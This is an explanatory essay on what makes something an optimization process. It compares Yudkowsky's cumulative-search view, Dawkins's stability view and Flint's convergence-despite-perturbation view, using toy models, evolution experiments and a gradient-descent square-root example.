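# Optimization processes compared with stable things and one-time events

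## Three reasons for finding something in the world

An optimization process moves a system toward states that rank higher by some criterion, whether or not anything in the system represents that criterion. Natural selection is the standard example. Over many generations it produces organisms that reproduce better, although nobody set that as a goal. An engineer improving a car is another example. Theorists of artificial intelligence use the concept to describe what evolution, human designers and capable machines might have in common, and related ideas appeared earlier in biology and in cybernetics, the study of control and feedback. The concept is easiest to understand when compared with two more ordinary reasons for finding something in the world, that it lasts a long time or that it came about once by chance.

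Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and AI researcher, drew the contrast in this form in his 2008 essay "The First World Takeover". He wrote it during a written debate with the economist Robin Hanson over how abruptly advanced AI might change the world. The essay is the seventh chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book of the debate.

The first example is helium, which makes up about a quarter of the ordinary matter in the universe by mass. Most of it formed in roughly the first twenty minutes after the Big Bang. We find helium today because a lot of it formed and its nucleus, two protons and two neutrons bound tightly together, does not decay.

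A dozen molecules in a puddle might drift into a ring, which heat knocks apart a moment later. Almost the whole explanation for finding the ring is that molecules in a puddle are always in some arrangement, and we looked while they were in this one.

Butterflies are harder to explain. Yudkowsky guessed that the cells and biochemistry of a single butterfly would entertain a castaway for longer than all the stars in the visible universe. Butterflies come from earlier butterflies, through a very long line of ancestors in which the variants that reproduced better left more descendants. Durability can't explain why there are so many, since most adults live for only weeks. Chance can't explain it either, since nobody expects a jar of the right chemicals to yield a butterfly, however long one shakes it.

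### Formation times duration

In a universe without optimization, according to Yudkowsky, the chance of seeing a thing is its chance of forming by accident times how long it lasts. "Chance of forming" has to mean a rate here, such as formations per day. The same relation is known in queueing theory as Little's law, which says that the average number of customers in a shop equals the rate at which they arrive times the average length of a visit.

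Suppose a loose cluster of molecules forms in a pool a million times a second and falls apart after a microsecond. At any moment the pool holds one such cluster on average. A certain crystal forms in the same pool only once a day, but it lasts a thousand years. Once the pool is old enough for crystals to dissolve as fast as they form, it holds about 365,000 of them. The cluster forms some 86 billion times as often as the crystal, and anyone who dips a cup into the pool will still come up with crystals. (The result depends on asking what is there at a given moment. Someone who sat by the pool for a year and counted formations would record almost nothing but clusters.)

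Carbon production in stars is a real example. In the core of a star that burns helium, pairs of helium nuclei constantly fuse into beryllium-8, which has a half-life of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁷ seconds. Even while the reaction is running well, there is only about one beryllium-8 nucleus for every hundred million helium nuclei. Occasionally another helium nucleus hits one before it breaks up, producing an excited form of carbon. This nearly always breaks up too, but about once in 2,400 times it settles into ordinary carbon-12. Both the collision and this outcome are rare, but carbon-12 accumulates because it is stable. The rule needs a small adjustment for things that never decay, like carbon-12 and helium. Their losses never catch up with formation, so the relevant time is how long they have been accumulating.

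A *stable thing* is an object or pattern that is common because it lasts once formed. An *accident* is a one-time event or chance formation that does not change the odds of another like it. This last condition covers only the odds of similar things. Yudkowsky grants that events before life affected one another's odds: a long-lived star made planets more likely, and a planet made it more likely that organic molecules would form in some pool. But a star that burned for an unusually long time did not pass that trait on to other stars. Something can also be both an accident and a stable thing, such as a crystal that forms by chance and then persists. The two categories correspond to two factors that are multiplied together: how likely a thing is to form and how long it lasts.

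Multiplying how often something forms by how long it lasts can't explain butterflies, because they are far too improbable to form by accident. Yudkowsky measures this improbability in bits of optimization, where each bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one reached. At forty bits, that share is about one in a trillion, so blind sampling should need around a trillion tries to hit something that good. At a thousand bits, it is one in 10³⁰¹. Yudkowsky would not expect to find such a thing anywhere in a universe where things form only by accident, however long it would last once formed.

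### Copying

On Yudkowsky's account, the situation changed with the first *replicator*, a pattern that causes copies of itself to be made. Suppose it had a 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming and then made ten billion copies of itself in a tidal pool. The chance of finding the pattern in a random sample goes up ten-billionfold, to 10⁻²⁰, even though the pattern did not form often and no single copy has to last long. Yudkowsky imagines an observer from the lifeless universe calling this a "third reason for seeing a lot of something".

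Copying changes the earlier rule that the number present equals formation rate times duration. If *a* specimens form by accident each day, each existing specimen makes *b* copies a day, and a fraction *d* of specimens is lost each day, then the number present, *N*, changes by *a* + *bN* − *dN* per day. Without copying, *N* levels off at *a*/*d*, which matches the earlier rule because the average lifetime is 1/*d* days. When *b* is greater than *d*, *N* grows exponentially until the raw material runs out, and *a* hardly matters once copying is established. A molecule that lasts a day on average and makes two copies a day would grow from one specimen to ten billion in a little over three weeks, provided the first few survived.

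That is enough to fill a pool with one kind of molecule. It is not enough to get a butterfly, and Yudkowsky's imagined observer might well have expected the whole business to stop at the walls of the pool. The further ingredient was error. Some copies differed from the original, a few of those copied better, and they became the starting point for the next round of errors. (How much work this cumulative search does is the first point on which later accounts divide.)

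Yudkowsky credits the optimizing to the process of evolution, not to the first replicator. That molecule arose by accident and did not improve anything by design or foresight. It is no longer common, because its descendants displaced it. If the replicator had done the optimizing, we would expect the world to be full of it. The cycle of copying, error and unequal success lasted, though it too began by accident, without any earlier optimization.

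Natural selection was one of three cases behind the general concept of an optimization process. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* (2008), Yudkowsky recalls having treated evolution and human intelligence as opposites, one blind and the other able to look ahead. The third case was a plot device for an unfinished science-fiction story, a physical effect that restricted which outcomes could happen but involved neither thought nor evolution. He then had to generalize, and described an optimization process as something that "squeezes the future into a narrow region of the possible". Because electrons don't want anything, he deliberately left out goals, which he considered a mentalistic notion that invites the reader to picture someone wanting something.

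### A ball in a valley

Describing regions of the possible requires some vocabulary from the mathematics of change, which a ball rolling in a valley can illustrate. Predicting what the ball will do next takes two numbers, its position and its velocity, because a ball crossing the valley floor at speed will move differently from one at rest there. Each pair of numbers is a *state*, and the *state space* is the set of all states the system could be in. The laws of motion determine how the state changes, and the sequence of states the ball passes through is its *trajectory*.

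With friction, the ball swings back and forth for a while and comes to rest at the bottom. Cosma Shalizi's notebook *Dynamical Systems (Including Chaos)* (2025) calls a set of states an *attractor* if the set stays the same under the dynamics and every state close enough to it moves toward it over time. The ball's resting state fits this definition. The *basin of attraction* is the region of starting states from which the system tends toward that attractor. Without friction, an ideal ball would roll back and forth forever, and its valley would have no attractor.

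A landscape can have several attractors. LibreTexts' *Bifurcation and Point Attractors* describes a valley with two low points, where the potential energy at position *x* is U(x) = 8 − 4x² + 0.5x⁴. The minima are at x = 2 and x = −2, where U is 0, and a ridge of height 8 separates them at x = 0. A ball released at x = 1 ends up at x = 2, and one released at x = −1 ends up at x = −2. A ball released at x = 3, where U is 12.5, has enough energy to cross the ridge, and the side it stops on depends on how fast friction drains that energy. A basin can therefore include starting points on both sides of the ridge. A ball placed exactly on top of the ridge will stay there in theory, but the slightest push sends it away, so the ridge top is not an attractor.

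Calling one state better than another requires a *state ordering*, a ranking of states from worse to better by some criterion. Alex Altair's *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023) uses an example similar to the ball, in which space probes land on a fog-covered planet and roll down into craters, and lower positions count as better. Altair stresses that the ordering need not be anybody's preference. It also does not measure *how much* better one state is than another, and it ranks each state regardless of what it will lead to later. By the criterion "safely back on Earth", a rock sample in a rocket on the launch pad ranks no higher than the same sample blown to pieces.

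Even for a ball, the ordering has to be chosen with care. If lower height counts as better, the ball improves as it rolls down but gets worse each time it overshoots and climbs the far slope. It never gets worse if we rank by total energy (kinetic plus potential), with less counting as better, because friction only removes energy.

Altair accepts that the ball is being optimized, in a very simple way, and wants a concept broad enough to cover both the crater and the rocket. Dovetail, a research group that studies the theory of agents, says in its glossary page *Optimization* that researchers do not agree on what optimization is, either formally or intuitively. Dovetail treats agents as a special type of optimization, different from a ball rolling into a valley because agents are "trying" to bring about the change. The quotation marks are Dovetail's, and much of the disagreement is about what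 could replace the word "trying".

### Products and optimizers

The three reasons seem to match three categories that philosophers distinguish, with stable things as objects, accidents as events and optimization as a process. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that objects exist while events happen, and that objects have fairly clear boundaries in space but vague ones in time, while the reverse is true of events. An object is wholly present at each moment of its existence, whereas an event takes up time. A process is something under way. For example, a ball is an object, its rolling is a process, and its coming to rest is an event.

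The distinction between objects and processes doesn't match Yudkowsky's distinction between stable things and optimized ones. The burning of a star is a process, but it optimizes nothing, at least by Yudkowsky's account. A whirlpool looks like an object but exists only as long as the water keeps turning. Galton and Mizoguchi (2009) argue in *The Water Falls but the Waterfall does not Fall* that objects and processes depend on each other, and that an object is a kind of interface between the processes inside it and those outside. Yudkowsky's distinction classifies explanations, and one thing can need more than one explanation.

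Several of these reasons apply to a cat. It is a persistent object that lasts perhaps fifteen years. It is also a product of optimization, since natural selection shaped its body over many generations. And it is an *optimizer*, meaning the part of a system to which the system's optimization can be traced. For example, a cat in a barn with mice moves the barn toward states with fewer mice. If the cat is a calico, the exact layout of its patches is partly an accident of development.

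A product of optimization need not be an optimizer itself. Yudkowsky uses the example of a car, which is a very improbable arrangement of its parts compared with the heaps that random jumbling would produce, but which did none of the designing. Animals are less clear-cut. Beavers build dams and bees build hives, but neither worked out how to do so from scratch, and neither could learn to build what the other builds. Most of the optimization behind a dam took place in the evolution of beavers. A cat's brain does learn, but what it learns is lost when the cat dies, so Yudkowsky considers the lasting effect of cats as optimizers to be small. Humans pass on skills through speech and writing, so their products grow more complex over time.

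The valley has no such part. The slope, gravity and friction together bring the ball to rest at the bottom, and it would not settle there if any of them were missing.

Yudkowsky distinguishes the process behind the butterfly from those behind helium and a chance ring of molecules by its cumulative search, in which earlier successes change what is tried next. The AI researcher Alex Flint looks instead for a system that reaches a small set of target states from many starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. The evolutionary biologist Richard Dawkins treats the survival of the fittest as a special case of the survival of stable things, which would make the difference between the butterfly and helium much smaller than it seems. Another view is that an optimizer does what it does because of the effects of doing it. These answers agree on the easy cases but disagree about the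 ball, which does no searching and still ends up at the bottom from almost anywhere on the slopes.

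## The view that cumulative search makes the difference

Yudkowsky's own answer is that cumulative search makes the difference. Before life, each new star was another draw from the same distribution, no matter how long earlier stars had burned. Imperfect copying changes the distribution, because a molecule that replicates well produces copies that are identical to it or differ by a few errors. The next molecule to form in the pool is therefore likely to match or closely resemble one that already replicated well.

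Yudkowsky accepts the ten-billionfold gain from plain copying as a kind of optimization, but he thinks the copying errors mattered vastly more than the quantity. A single mountain on the early Earth probably outweighed all the copies of the first replicator. If someone replaced a few tons of primitive replicators with a few dozen modern cells, the mass of living things would collapse, but the history of life would jump ahead by billions of years, and the cells would make up the lost mass in a handful of doublings. Yudkowsky also imagines a small device that calculates how well a pattern would replicate, records the score, and tries more neighbours of high-scoring patterns. He thinks it would carry out the same search with hardly any material, because the number of copies in natural selection is just a way of keeping score.

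The first replicator's 10⁻³⁰ chance of forming is an assumed figure, and recent chemistry suggests that it may be too low. In *A small polymerase ribozyme that can synthesize itself and its complementary strand*, Gianni, Kwok and colleagues (2026) describe QT45, an RNA molecule only 45 building blocks long that they found in pools of random sequences. A random strand of that length has about one chance in 10²⁷ of being QT45, but the team infers that molecules of this type are more common among possible RNAs than chemists had thought. QT45 is slow, with yields of about 0.2% in 72 days, and it needs ready-made building blocks. It assembles its complementary strand with 94.1% accuracy at each position. If the errors are independent, the average new strand contains two or three of them, and only about one in fifteen has none. An early replicator like this would have had plenty of variation but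 would have had trouble preserving the sequences that worked.

Yudkowsky uses "search" to mean looking around a neighbourhood for something that scores higher on some criterion, then looking around the neighbourhood of that thing, and so on. He does not count the chain from stars to planets to tidal pools as search, because a planet is not a variant of a star and no criterion ranks the two. Nor did a pool with unusually good chemistry lead to more pools like it, some of them slightly better. He takes one intermediate case seriously, a ring of chemicals in which each makes the next more likely to form and the last makes the first more likely. Such a ring reproduces itself, so it could have been the start of natural selection.

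### A world of 100 digits

Accident, durability and search can be quantified in a toy world that contains one string of 100 binary digits. One possible string is the best, and the others rank by how many digits they share with it. There are 2¹⁰⁰ possible strings (about 1.3 × 10³⁰), so the chance of drawing the best one at random happens to be close to the 10⁻³⁰ that Yudkowsky assigned to his replicator.

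If a fresh random string appears at every step, it takes about 2¹⁰⁰ tries on average to get the best one. At a billion tries a second, that would take 40 trillion years, almost 3,000 times the age of the universe. Doubling the number of tries adds only about one more matching digit, so ten billion tries are enough to match about 33 digits chosen in advance. In *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, Arthur (2026) uses the same logarithmic relationship to argue against the idea that a planet that regulates its own environment could arise by luck because there are so many planets. The Milky Way may have a trillion planets, but a trillion tries would match only about 40 binary digits.

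If each correct digit doubles the time a string lasts before a fresh random string replaces it, the best string lasts 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as the worst. The share of time it fills is its duration divided by the total for all the strings. Each digit contributes a factor of 2 if it is correct and 1 if it is wrong, so the total is (2 + 1)¹⁰⁰, or 3¹⁰⁰. The best string therefore fills (2/3)¹⁰⁰ of the time, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸.

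Durability makes the best string about three trillion times as common as it would be if all strings lasted equally long, but someone who looks at a random moment will still practically never see it. They will typically find a string with about 67 correct digits instead of 50. Only one random string in 2,300 has at least 67.

Cumulative search flips one digit at random and keeps the flip only if the result is better. When *m* of the 100 digits are wrong, a flip has an *m*/100 chance of correcting one of them, so the next improvement takes 100/*m* flips on average. Starting with 50 wrong digits, the expected total is 100/50 + 100/49 + … + 100/1, or about 450 flips. On average, the first correction takes two flips, the last takes 100, and the last ten together take nearly 300.

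Doerr and Doerr (2013), in *Collecting Coupons with Random Initial Stake*, prove that starting from a random string, which may have more or fewer than 50 wrong digits, shortens the wait by half a flip. As long as the search keeps every improvement, their result holds for any ranking in which correcting a digit always counts as one, whether it doubles the string's duration or adds one second.

The gap widens quickly for longer strings. *There's plenty of time for evolution* (2010) considers a word of 20,000 letters from an alphabet of 40. In each round, a searcher guesses all the missing letters at once and keeps the correct ones, which completes the word in about 390 rounds. Guessing a whole new word each time would take 40 to the power of 20,000 attempts, a number with about 32,000 digits.

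Dawkins used a similar example with a line from *Hamlet*, and people often object that natural selection has no target sentence. Arthur replies that the target keeps the model simple. The question is how long it would take to get from simple beginnings to something improbable, such as an eye, if improvements accumulate. The target string stands for a landscape with a single peak.

A more serious worry is that the toy world makes every intermediate step useful. Arthur illustrates this with a word puzzle in which HEAD must become TAIL one letter at a time, with a real word at each step. One route goes through HEAL, TEAL, TELL and TALL. It takes five changes although only four letters differ, and some pairs of words have no route. In the worst case that still has a route, the corrections must come in a single fixed order. Each correction in the 100-digit world would then take 100 flips. The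 total would be about 5,000 flips, which is eleven times as many as before but still far fewer than 2¹⁰⁰.

### How much has to be kept

Arthur gives three conditions for cumulative selection and doesn't mention copying in any of them. A system's features must vary at random, some states must last longer than others, and the system must have memory, meaning that how long the current state lasts is similar to how long recent states lasted. Fresh random draws don't meet the memory condition because they keep nothing from earlier draws. A stack of increasingly fine sieves fails for lack of variation, because the small stones that come out at the bottom were already in the gravel poured in at the top, even though the gravel seems to go through repeated selection.

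A search can have more or less memory, and the 100-digit world can show how much it needs. Suppose that in Arthur's model, wrong digits are redrawn at random at some rate, and correct digits are redrawn at a fraction *r* of that rate. A redraw may produce the same digit. In the long run, each digit is correct 1/(1 + *r*) of the time, and the whole string is correct (1/(1 + *r*))^100 of the time.

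| How often correct digits change, compared with wrong ones | Share of time each digit is correct | Share of time the whole string is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often | 1/2 | 8 × 10⁻³¹ |
| Half as often | 2/3 | 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ |
| A tenth as often | 10/11 | 1 in 14,000 |
| A 99th as often | 99/100 | 37% |

The last row corresponds to Arthur's estimate of the error threshold, above which cumulative selection breaks down. A search can therefore tolerate some forgetting, but less as the string gets longer.

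The second row makes it hard to draw a sharp line between durability and search. It has the same value, (2/3)¹⁰⁰, as the world where good strings merely lasted longer, because a correct digit carries twice the weight of a wrong one in both. As correct digits become more durable relative to wrong ones, the results in the table go from hopeless odds to a working search without a break. At least in this model, that enormous difference comes from how well the separate parts of a partial success last.

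Selection can keep each winner without making cumulative progress. In biology, one variant of a gene can beat a second, which beats a third, which beats the first. A population could cycle through these variants forever, even though each success shapes what comes next. Yudkowsky says we can't interpret such a system as optimizing while it cycles, because no consistent ranking puts each winner above the variant it replaced.

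### Landscapes without clues

The flipping procedure finds the best string in 450 steps because each flip that corrects a digit raises the score. If the best string scored 1 and every other string scored 0, almost no flip would change the score, and even a procedure that accepts ties would wander at random. It would need slightly more than 2¹⁰⁰ steps on average, which is worse than fresh draws, because it would keep returning to strings it had already tried. Computer scientists call this a needle problem, after the needle in the haystack. *The Runtime of Random Local Search on the Generalized Needle Problem* (2024) gives an exact formula for the time this kind of search takes on a wider family of such problems.

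A landscape can also lead the search away from the best string. If the best string scores highest but every other string scores higher the more digits it gets wrong, the flipping procedure will almost certainly end up at the exact opposite of the best string and stay there. Random draws would do better, though still poorly.

The no-free-lunch theorems generalize this. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) credits them to David Wolpert and William Macready, who proved in 1997 that no search algorithm beats random search when averaged over all possible landscapes. The idea is easiest to see if we assign every string a score by lottery. The scores of the strings we have tried then carry no information about the others, so it makes no difference which one we try next. (The theorems count only new tries, so an algorithm gets no penalty for going back to an old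 string.)

Wolpert (2020), in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, compares two procedures for finding low values, one that goes downhill and one that goes uphill. Over all possible landscapes, the downhill procedure's wins and losses against the uphill one balance out when each is weighted by its margin. Wolpert does not claim that all landscapes are equally likely in practice. He argues that a search method's performance depends on how well it fits the problems it is used on, so any argument for a method has to include some assumption about those problems.

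Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, explain that when all the landscapes in a set are equally likely, the theorem holds only if the set is closed under permutation. This means that shuffling any landscape's scores among the strings always gives another landscape in the set. The set of needle problems meets this condition, because shuffling the scores only moves the needle. If the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every method that never repeats a try needs about 2⁹⁹ tries on average.

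The 100-digit world with graded scores fails the test. Neighbouring strings there differ in score by exactly one, out of a possible 100, whereas a random shuffle would put very different scores next to each other. Igel and Toussaint show that the theorem does not hold under any limit on steepness that keeps neighbours from differing by the full range of scores. Natural landscapes plausibly have such limits, because a small change to a molecule often has a small effect. But the theorem's failure only makes it possible for one method to be better than another, and the better method need not be the one that keeps improvements, as the misleading landscape shows.

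Yudkowsky's account therefore depends on the world as well as the process, because good designs have to be near better ones often enough. He assumes this when he compares evolution to a search that leaps between islands, where good islands tend to be next to even better ones. The assumption seems right for life on Earth, but in a world where it was false, a cycle of copying, error and unequal success could run for billions of years and produce very little.

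Life on Earth may have had to cross flat stretches too. *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues, 2014) models a genetic sequence that must come within a certain distance of a target before natural selection affects it. With the four letters of DNA, a random sequence differs from the target at about three quarters of its positions. If the target region does not extend that far out, the expected time to find it grows exponentially with the length of the sequence. This is true even for a population that starts only a few mutations away, since there are far more ways to drift away than to drift closer. Running many independent searches in parallel doesn't solve the problem if they start far away. Recombination, the mixing of genetic material from different parents, shortens the search by at most a factor proportional to the sequence's length.

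Their proposed solution is that evolution repeatedly starts from something nearly right. For example, gene duplication could keep supplying spare copies of a working gene that is a few mutations away from a new function. Most copies would drift away without gaining that function, but with enough copies, one would very probably gain it in a feasible time.

The same method works in the needle version of the 100-digit world. If a string has three wrong digits, three random flips correct all of them with a probability of 3/100 × 2/100 × 1/100, or six in a million. If we return to that string after every failure, it takes about 170,000 attempts, or half a million flips, to reach the best string. Without returning, it would take around 2¹⁰⁰ flips. This is still cumulative search by the definition used here, because each attempt starts from an earlier success, even though nothing rewards the steps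 in between.

### What counts as a new state

Cumulative search can take a system to states it has never been in. Using new states as the mark of optimization requires defining "new", which can mean at least three things. A state may be *unvisited*, meaning that this system has not been in it before. It may be *improbable*, meaning that the system would hardly ever get there without search. Or it may be *new in kind*, like the first winged flight.

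New states are common, and reaching them doesn't require optimization. When a gas spreads through a room, the exact positions and velocities of its molecules form a combination that has almost certainly never occurred before, and a moment later they form another. In the 100-digit world, blind drawing produces more new strings than search does. In 450 steps, blind drawing goes through about 450 different strings, while the flipping procedure settles on only about 50 new ones on the way to the best.

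Improbability is closer than novelty to what Yudkowsky has in mind, and it is what bits of optimization measure. The best string is no more novel than any other string the system has not visited, but it is extremely unlikely to turn up in 450 random draws. The search reaches it through a series of short steps, each quite likely given the one before. To call the result improbable, we need a baseline for what would have happened without the search.

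Nothing new in kind can happen in the 100-digit world, because anyone could describe all 2¹⁰⁰ strings in advance. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, builds on work by Wolfgang Banzhaf and colleagues to define what would count as new in kind. Taylor starts with a model of the system and a more general set of concepts for building such models. Exploratory novelty fits the existing model, like a new species with a different number of vertebrae. Expansive novelty requires a change to the model but no new concepts, and a possible example is a species that moves into a new ecological niche. Transformational novelty requires a new concept, as flight or vision might have done. Because the classification depends on the starting model, two biologists who agree about what happened could still classify it differently.

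A long-running experiment with twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* provides a real case. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, recount how one population evolved the ability to feed on citrate after 15 years, though citrate had been abundant in its environment all along. The descendants of these cells came to dominate their population and then diversified. Leon and colleagues conclude that the new ability depended on the cells keeping their potential to adapt until competition had eased. By Taylor's standards this looks like expansive novelty, since feeding on a carbon source is an old concept and citrate was a new instance of it. After 30 years, none of the other eleven populations had evolved this ability, although they had the same food available, which shows how much can depend on the path a population takes.

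Researchers who study *open-ended evolution*, the continuing production of new forms without an obvious limit, have tried to make these ideas exact. Adams, Zenil and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Definitions of Unbounded Evolution and Innovation Reveal Universal Mechanisms*, start from the fact that a finite system with fixed deterministic rules must eventually repeat itself if nothing disturbs it. A system with six possible states must return to an earlier state within six steps, and then it repeats the same loop. They call the evolution of part of a larger system unbounded if the part goes longer without repeating than an isolated system of its size could. They call it innovative if no isolated system of that kind could go through the same sequence of states under any single allowed rule. In one of their examples, state 6 leads to itself at one point and to state 4 at another, which can't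 happen under a single fixed rule.

Adams and colleagues require both properties to exclude trivial cases. They test the idea on rows of cells that are each 0 or 1 and change according to their own value and those of their two neighbours. Under Rule 30, a row can keep producing new patterns if its ends are open. But the same patterns would appear inside a longer, isolated row under the same rule, so this doesn't count as innovation. The team then let the rule change over time. The best results came when the changes depended partly on the row's own state, and this was the only mechanism that kept working as the rows got longer.

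These definitions of open-endedness do not rank any state above another, so a row of cells can meet them without getting better at anything. The search in the 100-digit world reaches a better state with every accepted flip and then stops for good. Open-endedness and optimization are therefore different properties, although life seems to have both.

Other definitions include some form of improvement. Taylor requires the novelty to be adaptive, and *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* (2026) asks whether increasingly valuable performance requires a learner to keep acquiring information at a rate that does not fall to zero. Definitions also differ on how much novelty is enough. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) follows Banzhaf and colleagues in excluding variation within an existing model, because any dynamical system has it. Taylor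 includes such variation, arguing that a finite space of possibilities can be too large to exhaust in the lifetime of the universe. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) reports that there is still no full consensus on a definition.

Optimization does not require new states, as a thermostat shows. On a cold night it brings a room back to 20 degrees, a temperature the room has reached on most other nights that winter. The room moves toward states that rank higher by closeness to 20 degrees, so this is an optimization process in the broad sense. But it involves no cumulative search, because a simple thermostat switches the heating on below one temperature and off above another, regardless of what happened on earlier nights.

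## The view that an optimizer is a system that converges despite disturbance

The thermostat also brings the room back to 20 degrees after someone opens a window. Alex Flint treats this kind of recovery as the mark of an optimizing system, even when no search takes place.

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to evolve toward a target set of states from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction. It must keep this tendency after a *perturbation*, a change to its state along the way. Yudkowsky judges optimization by how improbable the outcome was, whereas Flint judges it by whether the system would still have reached the same outcome if something had interfered.

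The system includes whatever does the work. Flint imagines a team of builders in a sealed chamber with food, lighting, power, a blueprint and materials. If an intruder takes down a wall at night, the builders rebuild it the next day. But if the intruder scrambled the atoms in the chamber thoroughly enough, there would be no builders left to build the house.

### The square root of two

Flint's main example is a short program that finds the square root of two by searching for the number *x* that minimizes (*x*² − 2)². The program uses gradient descent. At each step, it calculates the slope at its current estimate, 4*x*(*x*² − 2), and moves the estimate slightly downhill by subtracting a thousandth of the slope.

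The first estimate is 1, where the slope is 4 × 1 × (1 − 2), or −4. Subtracting a thousandth of the slope from the estimate gives 1.004. The slope there is about −3.984, so the next estimate is 1.008, and the one after that is 1.012. After 100 steps the estimate is 1.291.

Suppose we pause the program and overwrite the estimate with 3. The slope at 3 is 84, so the next step lowers the estimate to 2.916.

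| Steps completed | Estimate without interference | Estimate after we overwrite it at step 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1.291 | 3.000 |
| 103 | 1.296 | 2.771 |
| 110 | 1.307 | 2.420 |
| 200 | 1.387 | 1.536 |
| 300 | 1.409 | 1.436 |
| 500 | 1.414 | 1.415 |

The program stops when the slope is almost zero. That takes about 1,290 steps without interference and about 1,380 with it, and the answer to eight decimal places is 1.41421356 either way. Most programs would crash or give a wrong answer if we overwrote a central variable while they were running.

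The basin is smaller than Flint suggests when he includes every number the computer can represent. If we overwrite the estimate with a positive number below about 15.8, the program still finds the right answer. If we overwrite it with 0, the slope is 0 and the program stops there. If we overwrite it with −1, the program finds the negative root. If we overwrite it with 23, the next estimates are about −25.5 and 40.5, and the swings keep growing. This is consistent with the definition, because Flint expects every basin to have an edge and says that a system dies when it goes over the edge.

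### Balls, trees, satellites and livers

Flint counts a ball in a valley as an optimizing system. We can move the ball or push it, and it will still end up at the bottom, provided it stays in the valley. But a cube in its place would not roll.

A growing tree also qualifies as an optimizer. Flint considers a sealed cube of space, 100 metres wide, that contains fertile soil, air and one tree. Only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of the cube's atoms contain a living tree, and the target set consists of those in which the tree is fully grown. This set includes trees of many different shapes. If we cut off a branch, the tree will still grow to full size, but with a different shape. It may even grow a new trunk if we cut it down at the base.

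According to Flint, billiard balls bouncing around a table are not an optimizing system, because moving one of them a few centimetres may change where all of them come to rest. But if the target set is every layout in which the balls are at rest, almost any starting state leads there, and moving a ball doesn't prevent it. When a reader pointed this out, Flint agreed that the table is an optimizing system in that sense. So whether the table counts as one under his definition depends on the choice of target set.

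A satellite's orbit is a stable thing, but the satellite is not an optimizing system, because it does not return to that orbit after a disturbance. If a satellite 400 kilometres above the Earth gains 10 metres per second of speed, the far side of its orbit rises by about 35 kilometres, and the satellite keeps following the new path.

Later in the essay, however, Flint gives a satellite in orbit as an example of a *limit cycle*, a loop of states that a system settles into, and says that all the states in such a loop belong to the target set. This is a slip, because a limit cycle also has to draw in nearby trajectories, and the trajectories near a satellite's orbit are just other orbits. A pendulum clock does have a limit cycle, since its swing returns to the usual width after a nudge. A satellite would have one too if thrusters and a controller corrected its path.

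A rock on a beach is a stable thing. Its molecules stay bound together, but they aren't moving toward a smaller set of arrangements, and if we break the rock, the pieces don't rejoin.

The AI researcher Daniel Filan used a bottle cap to challenge definitions under which something is an optimizer whenever an outcome would be much less likely without it. A cap keeps water in a bottle, and without it the water could end up almost anywhere. Flint's definition excludes the cap because the cap does not move the water from a larger set of states to a smaller one. A water molecule placed outside the bottle has no tendency to go back in. The cap is a stable thing and also a product of optimization, because people designed it to keep water in.

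Filan's other example is his liver. He could not earn money without it, but it would be absurd to say that the liver optimizes his bank balance. Flint replies that the person and the economy together form an optimizing system, and that asking which part does the optimizing may have no answer. He compares this to asking whether a planet or its star is doing the orbiting.

That seems premature, because we can use Flint's own test to distinguish the liver's effects. If blood sugar drops, the liver releases more glucose and the level recovers, but the liver does nothing different if the bank balance drops. The liver and the blood therefore form an optimizing system for blood sugar, while the liver has no comparable effect on income. Filan likewise accepts that the liver optimizes some things, but not income.

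### Robustness, duality and retargetability

Flint describes three ways in which optimizing systems differ. One is *robustness*, which is how many kinds of perturbation a system can recover from and how large they can be. A self-driving car can still reach its destination if we move it to another street, but probably not if we alter the memory that holds its software.

*Duality* is the extent to which we can separate the part that does the optimizing from the part it acts on. When a robot moves a vase across a room, the division is clear. We can put the vase almost anywhere and the robot will still succeed, but a tiny change inside the robot might disable it. This contrast is only a rough guide, since an AI system could run on several servers and keep working when one fails.

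By Flint's account, a tree is an optimizing system that can't be divided into an optimizer and a thing being optimized. Natural selection explains why there are seeds that grow into trees, but it doesn't make a particular seed grow. The tree's DNA seems a better candidate for the optimizer, because it stays the same while the tree changes around it. But every cell has its own copy, so damage to a few copies makes little difference, and the DNA does nothing without the rest of the cell.

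*Retargetability* is whether a microscopic change can give the system a new target while leaving it an optimizing system. Changing a few memory cells could make the robot take the vase to a different spot. If we change the 2 subtracted in the square-root program's slope formula to a 3, the program will find 1.732 instead. No microscopic change will make the ball settle somewhere else in the valley. A tree is in between, because growing leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells at once.

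Retargeting often works through a sensor. If we tamper with a thermostat's thermometer so that it reads two degrees too low, the room will settle at 22 degrees instead of 20.

### Attractors under another name

A review published alongside Flint's essay objects that he has redefined the attractor and added a redundant clause about perturbations. If every state in the basin leads to the target set, a perturbation can't prevent the system from getting there unless it pushes the system out of the basin. Flint himself says that his concept is very close to that of a dynamical system with attractors. The objection is correct as a criticism of the yes-or-no definition. Flint's contribution is mainly to ask how large the basin is, which changes it covers, and whether the target is easy to move.

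Attractors are also common. Readers of the essay pointed out that a metal bar with hot and cold patches reaches an even temperature from almost any starting pattern, and does so again if someone reheats one end. A leaf drying in the sun turns yellow. A knife gets blunt with use, and gets blunt again after someone sharpens it. Almost anything that ages predictably seems to count as an optimizing system.

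For cases like the metal bar, Flint replies that the target set is not small. Heat can spread evenly among atoms in vastly more ways than it can stay concentrated in one place, so the target set takes up nearly the whole basin. He applies the same argument to the universe, which is heading toward maximum disorder, and concludes that it is not an optimizing system, or is at most an extremely weak one.

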